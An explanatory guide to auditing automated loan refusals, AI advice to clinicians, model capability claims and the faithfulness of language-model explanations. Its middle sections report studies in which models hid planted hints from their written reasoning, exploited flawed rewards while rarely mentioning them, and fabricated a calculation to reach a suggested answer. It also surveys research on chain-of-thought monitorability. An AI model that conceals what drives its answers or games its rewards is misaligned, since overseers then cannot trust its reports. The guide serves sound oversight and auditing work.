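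The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four kinds of explanation. The simplest was a table of all the data available to the algorithm, with nothing on how it used them. The other three listed only the factors the algorithm had used and how important each was. Some of these also gave background on the data, and the fullest added the exact rule.

| Share of participants who | All the data | Factors used | Factors and background | Factors, background and rule |
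|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged the rejection based on incorrect data | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Challenged the rejection based on a single factor | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Challenged the rejection that ignored a high income | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| Identified the most important factor | 67% | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| Found the information sufficient | 62% | 74% | 75% | 78% |
| Felt confident about challenging a wrong decision | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |

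People who read the rule knew more about the algorithm and felt more confident, but they challenged fewer of its mistakes. Belton and colleagues suggest that these readers checked whether the lender had followed its rule without asking whether the rule was any good. The experiment couldn't confirm this, because its design didn't isolate how people reached their answers.

The researchers counted a rejection as wrong if it conflicted with their own simplified model of missed payments. A participant who read that the lender turns down anyone with a recent debt-collection account might reasonably have concluded that lenders are allowed to be strict, and so given an answer that was scored as wrong even though she understood the letter.

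Lenders should still disclose their rules. An applicant needs to know the conditions to work out what would get her the loan, and the experiment didn't test that task. Lenders should also tell her that she can dispute the rule as well as the figures, and then test whether people notice this.

The experiment also showed that people may not take in what a letter tells them. Every version stated that the tool helped staff to find riskier applications and didn't make decisions on its own. When the researchers asked what the algorithm did, only 46% of people who saw the plain table of data and about a third of those who saw the rule chose the correct description. Including such a sentence therefore doesn't prove that a lender informed its customers.

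### Doctors with AI advice

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help experts, who may be better than the public at recognising a bad reason. In their study, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023, 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with respiratory failure. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that some of the AI advice they received came from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One of these models rated pneumonia as highly likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the areas of the X-ray that the model had used.

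Without AI, clinicians made the right diagnosis about 73% of the time. Reasonably accurate advice raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heatmaps. Biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 with them, and the gap between those two figures was small enough to be chance. With the biased advice, the heatmaps highlighted bones outside the lungs, where low density was a sign of age. Someone who knew how to read the heatmaps would have noticed the bias, but many clinicians followed the advice anyway.

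Even with ordinary advice, explanations may add little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of such studies, describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. Adding a heatmap raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further improvement. The review rated only eight of the studies it covered as being at low risk of bias.

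Heatmaps are hard to read, so explanations in words might work better. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 20 cases to 101 American radiologists. A control group worked alone, while the others received advice written by GPT-4, which newer language models have since surpassed. The advice was either a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

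Radiologists who read the step-by-step reasoning did best, scoring 12.2 percentage points above the control group and 7.2 above those who got only the diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped them identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures make this doubtful. When the model was wrong, radiologists with the reasoning followed it 30% of the time, about as often as those with only the diagnosis (25% to 31%). The model was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning, in 80% of cases instead of 75%. In an analysis of only those cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning no longer had a significant effect.

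The lists of alternatives are more worrying. Radiologists who received one followed a wrong first suggestion between 63% and 80% of the time. In this experiment, they accepted wrong answers more often when they received a list, even though doctors use such lists in their own work and the lists seem to encourage thinking. People followed the advice about as often whether or not the explanation was correct.

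### When explanations reduce over-reliance

Providers often present explanations as a remedy for over-reliance, which means following a system when it is wrong. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Whether the AI explained its advice made no significant difference to how well they did.

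The individual experiments suggest that the average is near zero because explanations help in some situations and do harm in others, rather than because they never matter. The experiments also suggest three conditions under which explanations help.

The person should have something to check the explanation against. In the FCA experiment, more than nine in ten people noticed that a letter mentioned a debt-collection account they didn't have, and showing them only the factors the algorithm had used made this slightly easier. They did far worse when the fault was in the rule, because they couldn't learn from their own file what a good rule would be. The meta-analysis found a similar pattern. When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together did better than either alone, probably because more skilled people are also better at deciding when to overrule the AI. In one experiment that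 Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% and the AI 73%, and together they reached 69%, which was worse than the AI alone.

Making their own estimate first also seems to help people correct a model's mistakes. In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had 1,000 participants price every apartment before they knew that a model was involved. Those who then saw the model's arithmetic corrected its mistakes better than participants had in the first two experiments. The experiments differed in other ways too, so this comparison is only suggestive.

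The evidence is better for pointing out unusual cases. In the fourth experiment, the researchers randomly chose some participants to see a note saying that an apartment had a peculiar layout. Among participants who didn't see the note, those who saw the arithmetic corrected the model less, as before. With the note, this disadvantage practically disappeared, though transparency still gave no advantage.

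A lender can apply all three conditions to its loan officers. It can give them the original payslips and bank statements along with the system's summary, have them record their own view before they see the system's result, and flag applicants unlike those the system was built for. The auditor can then test whether the explanations help by giving officers a set of files that includes some planted errors and showing explanations to only half of the officers.

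This test should track both how often officers overturn wrong results and how often they leave right ones alone. An explanation that made officers suspicious of everything would lead them to overturn more wrong results, but also many more right ones.

The auditor can also check whether officers read the explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a suitable test, in which researchers shuffled the reasons attached to recommended insulin doses and showed them to clinicians without mentioning the shuffling. If loan officers accept shuffled reasons as readily as real ones, the real ones aren't contributing to their decisions. The test should use copies of old files, so that no applicant is affected, and the auditor should tell the officers about it afterwards.

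### A test of the loan letter

The original refusal letter is false, so the auditor should leave it out and compare two true letters. Version A is the adequate letter, a short paragraph that gives the applicant's figures and the lender's conditions. Version B contains the same facts in a different layout:

> We refused your loan application. Our software approves people who meet at least one of these conditions:
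>
> - They have savings of at least 10,000 euros. You have 9,500 euros.
> - They have an income of at least 30,000 euros **and** no missed payment in the past year. Your income is 28,000 euros and you missed one payment.

The participants should be people who have recently applied for a loan and been turned down, not students or the lender's staff. The auditor should invite them, pay them, and assure them that the lender won't see their answers. The auditor then assigns each of them a version at random. Every letter uses the invented applicant's figures, so that all participants can answer the same questions. They keep the letter in front of them throughout, because they would have it at home too and the test is not about memory.

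In the prediction task, participants say whether the lender would approve each of four other people:

| Savings | Income | Missed payments in the past year | Correct answer | Who is likely to get it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,500 euros | 22,000 euros | One | Approve | People who think a missed payment always leads to refusal |
| 3,000 euros | 34,000 euros | One | Refuse | People who think a good income is enough |
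| 3,000 euros | 34,000 euros | None | Approve | People who think everyone needs the savings |
| 9,000 euros | 26,000 euros | None | Refuse | People who think a clean record is enough |

A participant passes by getting all four right. Asking about new people is better than asking about changes to the applicant's own file, because a letter could list those answers and participants could copy them. If most people who fail make the same mistake, the lender knows which sentence to rewrite.

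The next-step task also tells participants that the applicant can save 200 euros a month, expects no raise, and wants the loan as soon as possible, and that her missed payment will be more than a year old in two months. Participants then choose whether she should apply again now, in two months, in three months, or only once her income has risen. The correct answer is three months, when she will have 10,100 euros. After two months she would have a clean record but only 9,900 euros, and the lender would refuse her again. Someone who still believes that the missed payment was the problem will probably choose two months.

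Sometimes a person who is refused a loan should complain rather than change their circumstances. In *What to explain when explaining is difficult?*, Asghari, Birner and colleagues describe a Finnish man whom a finance company refused a loan, although he had no negative credit record. He would have got it if he had been a woman, had lived in a city, or had spoken Swedish as his mother tongue. A tribunal prohibited the practice in 2018 as discrimination. If a test asks people what to do next after reading a letter that gives reasons like these, the right answer is to complain.

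Participants in such a test are imagining someone else's problem. Since both versions are true, the lender could also send each one to a random half of the people it refuses and count how many in each half reapply before meeting either condition. This would take months, and many people never reapply, but it would show what applicants do when their own money is at stake.

### How many people to recruit

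Suppose that 50% of people pass the prediction task with version A, and that the auditor wants to be able to detect a rise to 70% with version B. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of finding a real difference of the size they are looking for (the power). The number of people needed for each version is then roughly

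n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% chance. With 0.5 and 0.7, this is 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.21) / 0.04, or about 90 people per version. If one in ten is likely to drop out, the auditor should recruit 100.

Smaller improvements need far more people, because the difference is squared:

| Rise in the pass rate | People per version |
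|---|---|
| From 50% to 70% | About 90 |
| From 50% to 60% | About 385 |
| From 50% to 55% | About 1,560 |

The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) gives a target of 2,215 people per version for detecting a rise from 50% to 55%. This is higher than the figure in the table mainly because the researchers compared three versions with a fourth. More comparisons mean more chances of a false alarm, so they used a stricter significance level for each one.

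The loan letter test has a similar complication because it has two tasks. If the lender could declare success on either one, it should test each at a 2.5% significance level, which raises the number of people needed to about 110 per version. It is simpler to name the prediction task as the main measure in advance and report the other alongside it.

Ninety people are enough to compare two letters, but too few to estimate either letter's pass rate precisely. If 72 of the 90 pass, the observed rate is 80%, but the true rate among all refused applicants could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 87%. An auditor who has set a threshold of 80% should therefore decide beforehand whether the observed rate or the lower end of this range has to reach it. For the lower end to reach 80%, about 80 people would have to pass.

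### People who find the letter hard to read

Most experiments leave out the people who are most likely to misunderstand a letter. Asghari and colleagues point out that research on explanations has concentrated on developers and expert users and usually neglected lay people. Studies that do recruit the public mostly do so online, where anyone who struggles with written instructions is unlikely to sign up. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues accepted only workers with approval ratings above 97%, and had them answer a question about the instructions before continuing. This is sensible in a laboratory study of how people use models, but an audit that filtered its participants this way would overestimate how many applicants understand the letter.

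The FCA experiment also used an online panel. The sample description covers sex, age, ethnic background and employment, but not reading ability or first language. All four explanations used simplified language, so this experiment can't show either how much difference plain wording makes.

An auditor can reach more of these people through debt advice services, adult education classes, libraries and community organisations. It also helps to contact people by telephone or post as well as online. Asking people whether they read well is unreliable, because many are embarrassed to say no. A short reading exercise at the start works better, as long as the auditor uses it to describe the participants and not to exclude anyone.

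The letter should stay as the lender would send it, in the same language and print. The rest of the test can be made easier, so that it doesn't partly measure whether people understood the questions. A researcher can read the questions aloud, an interpreter can translate them, and participants can point to an answer. Some participants will say that they would normally show such a letter to a relative. The auditor can let them do so after they have answered alone, and record both results. If many people pass only with help, the letter should include the phone number of a service that can help them.

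As in the fidelity tests, these participants need a separate result and a large enough sample. Detecting a rise from 50% to 70% takes another 90 people from this group per version. If the budget doesn't allow that, the auditor can interview 15 or 20 of them at length, asking them to say what each sentence means as they read. The interviews will reveal misreadings that nobody at the lender had thought of, such as taking "savings of at least 10,000 euros" to mean the size of the loan, but they won't produce a reliable pass rate.

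People who drop out partway through the test should count as having failed. The FCA researchers did this with anyone who dropped out after seeing an explanation, though their overall dropout rate was only 1.6%. The rate may be much higher among people who have difficulty reading, and excluding those who drop out would make the worst letters look better than they are.

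## Checking claims about a general-purpose model's abilities and reasoning

The lender's rule does only one job. Suppose the lender buys a general-purpose language model to read applicants' payslips and bank statements and to draft its refusal letters. The lender would then depend on the provider's claims about what the model can do and on the model's text to explain refusals to customers, so an auditor has to check both.

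### Model cards, system cards and instructions for use

Most of a provider's claims are in its model card or system card. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019 as short documents describing what a model is for, how well it works for different groups of people, and how its developers tested it. A system card covers the whole product, including its safeguards, and can run to hundreds of pages for a leading model. The name doesn't reliably indicate the contents, since Google publishes a "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro while OpenAI and Anthropic publish "system cards" for similar products. The AI Act will also require providers of high-risk systems to give deployers instructions for use.

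None of these documents covers the lender's payslips. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) proposes separate audits of the provider, the model and each application built on it, partly because a language model is hard to assess apart from the setting in which people use it. Even if an audit of the model confirmed every figure in its model card, the lender would still have to find out whether the model can read a photo of a crumpled payslip.

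### Auditing one claim

Suppose the card claims that the model reads documents with 97% accuracy. The auditor should first check what this measures, because it could be the share of individual figures, whole documents or whole applications that the model reads correctly. If it is the share of documents, each application contains six, and errors are independent, the chance of reading all six correctly is 0.97⁶, or about 83%. About one applicant in six would then have at least one misread document. If the errors cluster in certain kinds of document, fewer applicants are affected, but the same people may have documents misread every time they apply.

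The difference between a single success and a run of successes is the subject of a benchmark from Google. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change details but not the task. The models answered every question six times. From these answers the researchers estimated two things:

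- how often a model gets a question right on a single try
- how often it would get an entire family right, with four tries at each of the four questions and all 16 answers correct

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on the first measure. On the second they averaged 86%, ranging from 81% to 92%.

Some of this drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97.8% of the time, with independent errors, would get 16 answers in a row right only about 70% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had that single-try score but got all 16 right 92% of the time, because it mostly missed the same few questions every time. Repeatable failures are easier to plan for than random ones, because a provider can describe them in the instructions and a deployer can send those cases to a person. Across all 18 models, repeatable and occasional failures each accounted for roughly half of the shortfall.

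The auditor next examines the test behind the claim, mainly how its designers chose the questions and whether the reference answers are right. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong, so their figures aren't error rates for everyday work. "Easy for people" also needs qualifying, because individual people answered 91% of the original questions correctly, which is below the best models' single-try scores, and nobody measured how consistent people are over 16 answers.

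Faulty reference answers can lower a good model's score. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known and much harder benchmark. In 16 of them, the reference answer was incorrect or physically impossible. To check for this problem, Kelly and colleagues had another model review the answers marked wrong, and it flagged only 3% as possibly correct.

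A score also means little if the model saw the questions during training. Kelly and colleagues keep about 80% of their questions private for this reason. The auditor of the lender's model should ask the provider whether the test documents were public, and build a new test set from the lender's own files.

Test conditions can matter more than the choice of model. Many models let the customer choose how much reasoning they do, and more reasoning costs more. *Humanity's First Exam* tested models without search or a calculator, and its headline scores come from the highest reasoning setting tested for each model. When the researchers switched Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its consistency on mathematical and rule-following questions fell from 98% to 55%, while on visual questions it barely changed. If the card reports results at the highest setting and the lender pays for the lowest,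 the claim may be true without showing how the model performs at the setting the lender uses.

The known failures deserve a separate look, because an average can hide the one weakness that matters. About 73% of the wrong answers were mistakes of visual perception, and reading text in images was among the models' weakest areas. This matters more to a lender that works from photographed payslips than to one that receives digital files. In 40% of the failures, counted by model and question, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. Such an error may be harmless if the model reads savings of 9,500 euros as 9,510, but not if it counts one missed payment when there were none.

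Finally, the auditor should test whether the intended readers draw the right conclusion. They could show the card to the lender's managers and ask how many of 1,000 applicants, with six documents each, would have at least one misread document. If errors are independent, the answer is about 170. A manager who answers 30 has applied the error rate per document to applicants, while one who asks whether the errors are independent has understood the claim more fully than the test requires. If most managers answer 30, the provider should rewrite the claim, even if it is accurate.

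### How much developers disclose

The card often won't contain enough information for these checks. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose, and the average was about 41 out of 100. IBM got 95, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. The average was 58 in 2024, but some of the fall may be due to new questions. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that the 2025 edition was the first to change them.

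The 13 companies earned 40% of the available points on capabilities and 32% on risks. Most published test results, but often with too little detail about their methods for outsiders to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, so buyers had to guess how much of a score came from memorized answers.

The index has limits as audit evidence. It covers models that have since been replaced, and it measures whether a company disclosed something, not whether it was true. Companies that prepared their own reports also scored much higher, so a low score partly reflects how much effort the company put into taking part. But its questions are a good basis for a contract. A lender can't make a provider publish its test methods, but it can refuse to buy a model without seeing them.

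### Why a model's account of its own answer may be wrong

Suppose the lender also has the language model read each file and recommend a decision. When a loan officer asks why it recommended refusal, the model generates a fluent paragraph the same way it generates any other text, by calculating what is likely to come next. Its input includes the earlier conversation, but nothing makes it use a record of the calculation that led to the refusal. Training may have taught it to write sensible explanations because people approve of them.

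An explanation written after the answer can't have influenced that answer. Many current models also write out their reasoning beforehand, which researchers call a chain of thought. This is better evidence of how the model reached its answer, because the answer can depend on the text already written. But the model may still reach a result early and then write an argument for it, or its answer may depend on something in the file that the argument leaves out.

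An auditor therefore has to treat both kinds of text as claims to test. The basic test works like this:

1. Run an unchanged file 40 times and count the refusals, because the model may not give the same answer every time.
2. Add one element that shouldn't affect the decision, such as a note from a colleague who writes that he would refuse this one.
3. Run the changed file 40 times.
4. If refusals rise by more than chance would explain, the note influenced the results.
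5. Read the reasons given in the new refusals and count how many mention the note.
6. Repeat this with other files and other changes.

Suppose refusals rise from 8 without the note to 32 with it. About 8 of the 32 would have happened anyway, so the note caused about 24. If only 6 of the 32 explanations mention the note, the explanations for at least 18 or so of those 24 leave out what caused the refusal.

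The test can prove only that an explanation is incomplete. An explanation that mentions the note may still omit something the auditor never thought of changing. If the refusals don't rise, the note might still have mattered in combination with something else, as the missed payment did in the lender's original rule.

The person who reads the explanations can also bias the result, since someone looking for the note may see traces of it that aren't there. In the experiments in *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), a separate model reads only the reasoning, not the final answer, and predicts whether an outside influence was at work. An auditor can similarly mix explanations from changed and unchanged files and ask a reader who doesn't know which is which to sort them.

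Random variation causes a subtler error. If the auditor selects the files in which the note seemed to matter most, some will have been selected by chance. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released test data and code from OpenAI that include a correction for this. Such corrections usually use cross-fitting, which means choosing the cases with one set of runs and measuring the effect with another. An auditor can do this by splitting the 40 runs in half.

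### What such tests have found

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues published an early test of whether language models' explanations reveal what influenced their answers. They gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A, or suggested an answer in the question itself. The models' answers shifted toward the favored option, but of 426 explanations supporting a biased answer, only one mentioned the bias.

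Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the same idea to models that reason at length, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, for example that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A, and looked at the cases in which the hint made the model switch to the suggested answer. In these cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Both acknowledged it less often on harder questions. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models on tasks with a flaw that rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six set-ups they mentioned it in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

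The 75% figure covers only questions where a planted hint changed Claude's answer, so it doesn't mean that 75% of all Claude's explanations were false. Such a hint is so easy to use that the model hardly needs to write about it. By contrast, the model may need written steps to correctly add up three months of income for a loan decision. Still, real files often contain notes from colleagues, earlier decisions and suggestive wording, which work much like hints.

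*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes questions about influence (why a model gave an answer) from questions about process (what steps it took). A refused applicant is mainly asking about influence. As the title indicates, even when a model needs to write out its reasoning, a reader may not learn what they want to know from it.

OpenAI's researchers are more positive about written reasoning. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues test whether someone who reads a model's reasoning can predict particular facts about its behaviour, which is less demanding than requiring a complete and true account. They found that leading models were generally but not perfectly readable in this sense, and that longer reasoning was usually more informative. Chen and colleagues, however, found that reasoning that hid a hint was on average longer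 than reasoning that disclosed it. Both results may be right, because the first compares different amounts of reasoning and the second compares honest accounts with incomplete ones, but an auditor cannot treat length as evidence of honesty.

How a provider builds a model also affects how informative its written reasoning is. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, November 2026) studied two indirect measures: how much a model can do without writing down its reasoning, and how far it can change that reasoning on instruction. Models that learned to predict text better in the first stage of training could do more without written reasoning, as could models with certain design changes. Further training by trial and reward, or on text written by other models, could make a model better able to change its reasoning on instruction.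 The researchers call both measures imperfect. They did not test whether a particular explanation was true, so a lender can't use their findings to defend or reject one.

Other work from October 2026 suggests that providers have some control over this. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that badly specified training rewards make written reasoning less informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training aimed at the problem made models' behaviour easier to predict from their reasoning on three benchmarks. Overall, though, several of the properties that let people follow a model's reasoning are weakening, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) had already described written reasoning as useful but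 fragile evidence, and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

An auditor should therefore record the exact model version and reasoning setting with every result, and repeat the test when the provider changes either. The auditor may also want to ask whether the provider tracks this property itself. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers publish one indicator for each of five conditions that must hold before anyone can rely on written reasoning. If several indicators are poor, the earliest condition that fails shows where the problem began.

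Many auditors won't see the model's full reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), which reviewed providers' documentation in May 2026, OpenAI showed its customers only summaries, and what Anthropic showed depended on the model and the settings. A summary can omit an important sentence, so auditors should ask to read the full text, on the provider's premises if necessary. Without it, they can still test the summary, but if it fails, they won't know whether the reasoning or the summary was at fault.

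### Tracing the computation

Researchers can sometimes examine a model's internal calculations instead of relying on its own account of its reasoning. This is difficult because each unit in a large network usually takes part in many unrelated tasks. Researchers at Anthropic therefore built a more readable substitute for parts of the network, made up of "features" that tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or numbers ending in 6. For a given prompt, they draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on the way to the answer. They then test the diagram by suppressing or swapping features in the original model and checking whether the answer changes as predicted.

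In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum, another worked out that 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5, and the two combined to produce 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method children learn at school, adding the digits in columns and carrying the one. That explanation justifies the result well, but it doesn't describe how the model reached it.

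Another case in the same paper resembles the hint test. The researchers gave the model a calculation that it couldn't do internally, along with a user's suggested answer. The model wrote out what looked like a calculation, but the trace showed it working backwards from the suggestion to find an intermediate number that would lead to that answer. Tracing showed how the written account was false, whereas the hint test could only have shown that the suggestion affected the model's answer.

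Such results take a lot of work and don't cover much. Anthropic reported in March 2025 that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts its researchers tried, and that it captured only a fraction of the computation even in those cases. A prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human effort. A loan file with three bank statements may contain thousands of words, and the lender refuses 5,000 people a year. Anthropic's figures describe an older model and an early version of the method, so an auditor should ask a specialist what is possible now before ruling it out.

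A non-specialist couldn't use the diagrams directly. They can contain hundreds of features, and a researcher has to group them, name them and decide which to leave out. A loan officer could understand the sentence "it estimated the sum and worked out the last digit separately", but she would have to trust the person who wrote it. In an audit, the specialist should state what they predicted from the diagram, which features they changed and what happened, so that a second specialist can repeat the work. The work also requires white-box access, which few lenders could provide for a model they rent. Anthropic has released tools that work on some small models with public parameters, but a result for one of those wouldn't show how the lender's model works.

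A less demanding method changes words in the prompt and measures how much the output shifts. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (Dehghani, 2025) uses dozens of altered prompts to produce a heatmap of the words that mattered most. Anyone who can query the model can do this, and the result, a coloured sentence, is easy to read. But it shows only which words affected the output, not the steps in between, and it has the general weaknesses of feature attribution. The evidence is also thin, because the thesis reports fidelity results for language models on only one prompt, "What is the meaning of life?", which is quite unlike a prompt about a bank statement.

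### When a language model drafts the refusal letter

What an auditor can certify depends mostly on whether the model makes the decision or only writes about it. In the safer arrangement, the lender's three-line rule determines the outcome, a log records which conditions the applicant failed, and the model turns the log into a letter. Because the log contains the true grounds for the decision, the auditor only has to compare the letter with the log and doesn't need to know how the model reasons.

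The model can still get the letter wrong. It might write:

> We refused your application because your savings of 9,500 euros are below the 10,000 euros we require, and because you have been with your current employer for only a short time.

The first reason is true, but the rule doesn't consider length of employment. The model may have added that reason because lenders often give such reasons. Kelly and colleagues saw something similar in 8% of wrong answers, where the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle and missed the changed detail, or accepted a false premise. If a lender's rule is unusual, some letters will probably explain a more common rule instead.

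If the model makes the decision itself, there is no separate log of the grounds, and the auditor can certify much less.

| Statement | The rule decides and the model drafts | The model decides and drafts |
|---|---|---|
| The figures in the letter match the applicant's documents | Yes, by comparison | Yes, by comparison |
| The stated grounds produced the refusal | Yes, from the log and a rerun | No, only that changing them changes the result |
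| A stated change would have led to approval | Yes, with one rerun | Only as a frequency, such as 49 approvals in 50 reruns |
| The letter omits nothing that mattered | Yes, because the rule is complete | No |
| The next version of the model will do as well | No | No |

The first row matters in both arrangements if the same model also reads the payslips.

The entries in the last column create a legal problem as well as a technical one. Under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, a lender in the EU that leaves such decisions to software must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. The model's own paragraph doesn't establish what those were, so the lender should base the letter on reruns of the file.

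Even in the safer arrangement, checking a sample of letters leaves uncertainty. If an auditor examines n letters and finds no false reasons, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. For 200 letters that is 1.5%, which would mean up to 75 letters with false reasons a year for a lender that refuses 5,000 people. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the auditor would need to check about 3,000 letters and find no false reasons.

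The lender can avoid most of this work by limiting what the model writes. Ordinary software can insert the grounds and figures from the log into fixed sentences, and the model can write the greeting, answer follow-up questions or translate the letter for someone to check. If the lender wants the model to write the whole letter, software should compare every figure and stated ground with the log before the letter goes out, and send any mismatch to an employee. The auditor can test this check by planting false reasons in a few hundred drafts and counting how many get through.

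## Examining a disputed decision

Tests on a sample of letters can show how often a lender gives false reasons, but not whether it treated a particular person correctly. Suppose the refused applicant tells the lender that its figures are wrong. She has a second account with 700 euros in it, so her savings are 10,200 euros, and she can prove that she made the payment the lender recorded as missed. An auditor who takes up her case has to establish what happened and whether it justifies reversing the refusal.

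### Reconstructing the decision

The auditor can proceed as follows:

1. Identify the version of the model that made the decision, with the settings and cut-offs in force that day.
2. Recover the input values exactly as the model received them, with the source and time of each.
3. Rerun the decision on those values, and only then change one value at a time.
4. Follow the case through every organisation that handled it, and compare what each one sent with what the next received.
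5. Find out what the human reviewer, if there was one, saw and did before the letter went out.
6. Compare all this with the reasons in the letter.

*DNative-Twin* (2026), a proposal for replaying the decisions of AI agents, also uses an unchanged rerun as the baseline for any further test. If the auditor skipped this rerun and entered the correct savings, an approval might only mean that the lender had updated its model since the refusal.

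One rerun is enough for the lender's three-line rule, but a language model may give different answers to the same file. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) analysed 2,957 recorded runs of AI systems, most of them agents, that sorted compliance alerts or handled faulty data. Each system ran each case three or eight times. Depending on the model and the task, the system reached the same decision every time in 64% to 100% of cases. The cases were synthetic, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

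The chance that all reruns agree depends on the number of runs. If a system gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, three runs have a 73% chance of all agreeing, while eight runs have a 43% chance. An auditor should therefore report a frequency, such as 37 refusals in 40 reruns. A different result on a single rerun doesn't prove that the lender's record is false.

Khatchadourian's logs also didn't distinguish the model's real answers from the defaults that the surrounding software entered when it couldn't find a valid decision in the model's output. An auditor should look for this weakness, because if a lender's software enters "refuse" whenever it can't read the model's output, some of its refusals have nothing to do with the applicant.

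The auditor also has to decide what to hold fixed. If the system requests a score from a credit agency during the rerun, it will get the current score. To find out why the system refused the applicant in March, the auditor should supply the agency's reply from March.

The fault may lie outside the lender. Piernot's *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* describes AI-assisted decisions as chains of models, data sources, business rules and people, often under the control of different organisations. The organisation that has to explain the decision often doesn't hold the evidence. Suppose the lender bought the applicant's account data from another company, whose software left out her second account because it was in joint names. The lender received a figure of 9,500 euros and applied its rule correctly, so an auditor who examined only the lender's system would find nothing wrong.

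A human reviewer's signature shows that they approved the result, but not what they checked. The auditor should find out whether the reviewer saw the bank statements or only the system's summary, how long they spent, and whether they changed anything. It helps to ask the reviewer to describe the case before showing them the letter, because they may otherwise repeat its reasons.

### Which records must exist

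*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on AI agents that trade in financial markets and examines whether a reviewer could reconstruct a single decision from records alone. This requires records of five things: time-stamped inputs, the agent's stated reasoning, a link between each order and its purpose, the model version and settings, and any human intervention. No study recorded more than three. Research prototypes may keep worse records than lenders do, but Piernot reports a similar gap in business software, where companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs without recording the model version, thresholds or later processing that shaped the result.

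For a refused loan, the auditor should ask for at least these records:

| Record | What follows if it is missing |
|---|---|
| Model or rule version, settings and cut-offs | A rerun may test a different model from the one that refused her |
| Input values, with sources and times | Nobody can tell whether the model used the right figures |
| Replies from outside services, such as a credit agency | A rerun may give a different result only because the data are newer |
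| What each organisation sent and received | Nobody can locate the error, and each organisation can blame another |
| What the reviewer saw, did and changed | The lender can't show that a person assessed the case |
| The letter as sent, with the source of its reasons | Nobody can compare the reasons with the decision |

If a record is missing, the decision may still have been right, but the lender can't show that it was, so the auditor should report the stated reasons as unverified. If the applicant has a dated bank statement and the lender has lost its input data, the auditor should accept her figure, because the lender decided what to keep. The GDPR supports this approach, since it requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they handle personal data accurately and transparently.

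Partial records are common, and *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) suggests a practical way to report them. Before anyone reruns a decision, a checker goes through six preconditions, such as a known model version and a complete set of inputs. It then classifies the rerun as possible, degraded or impossible, and lists the missing evidence.

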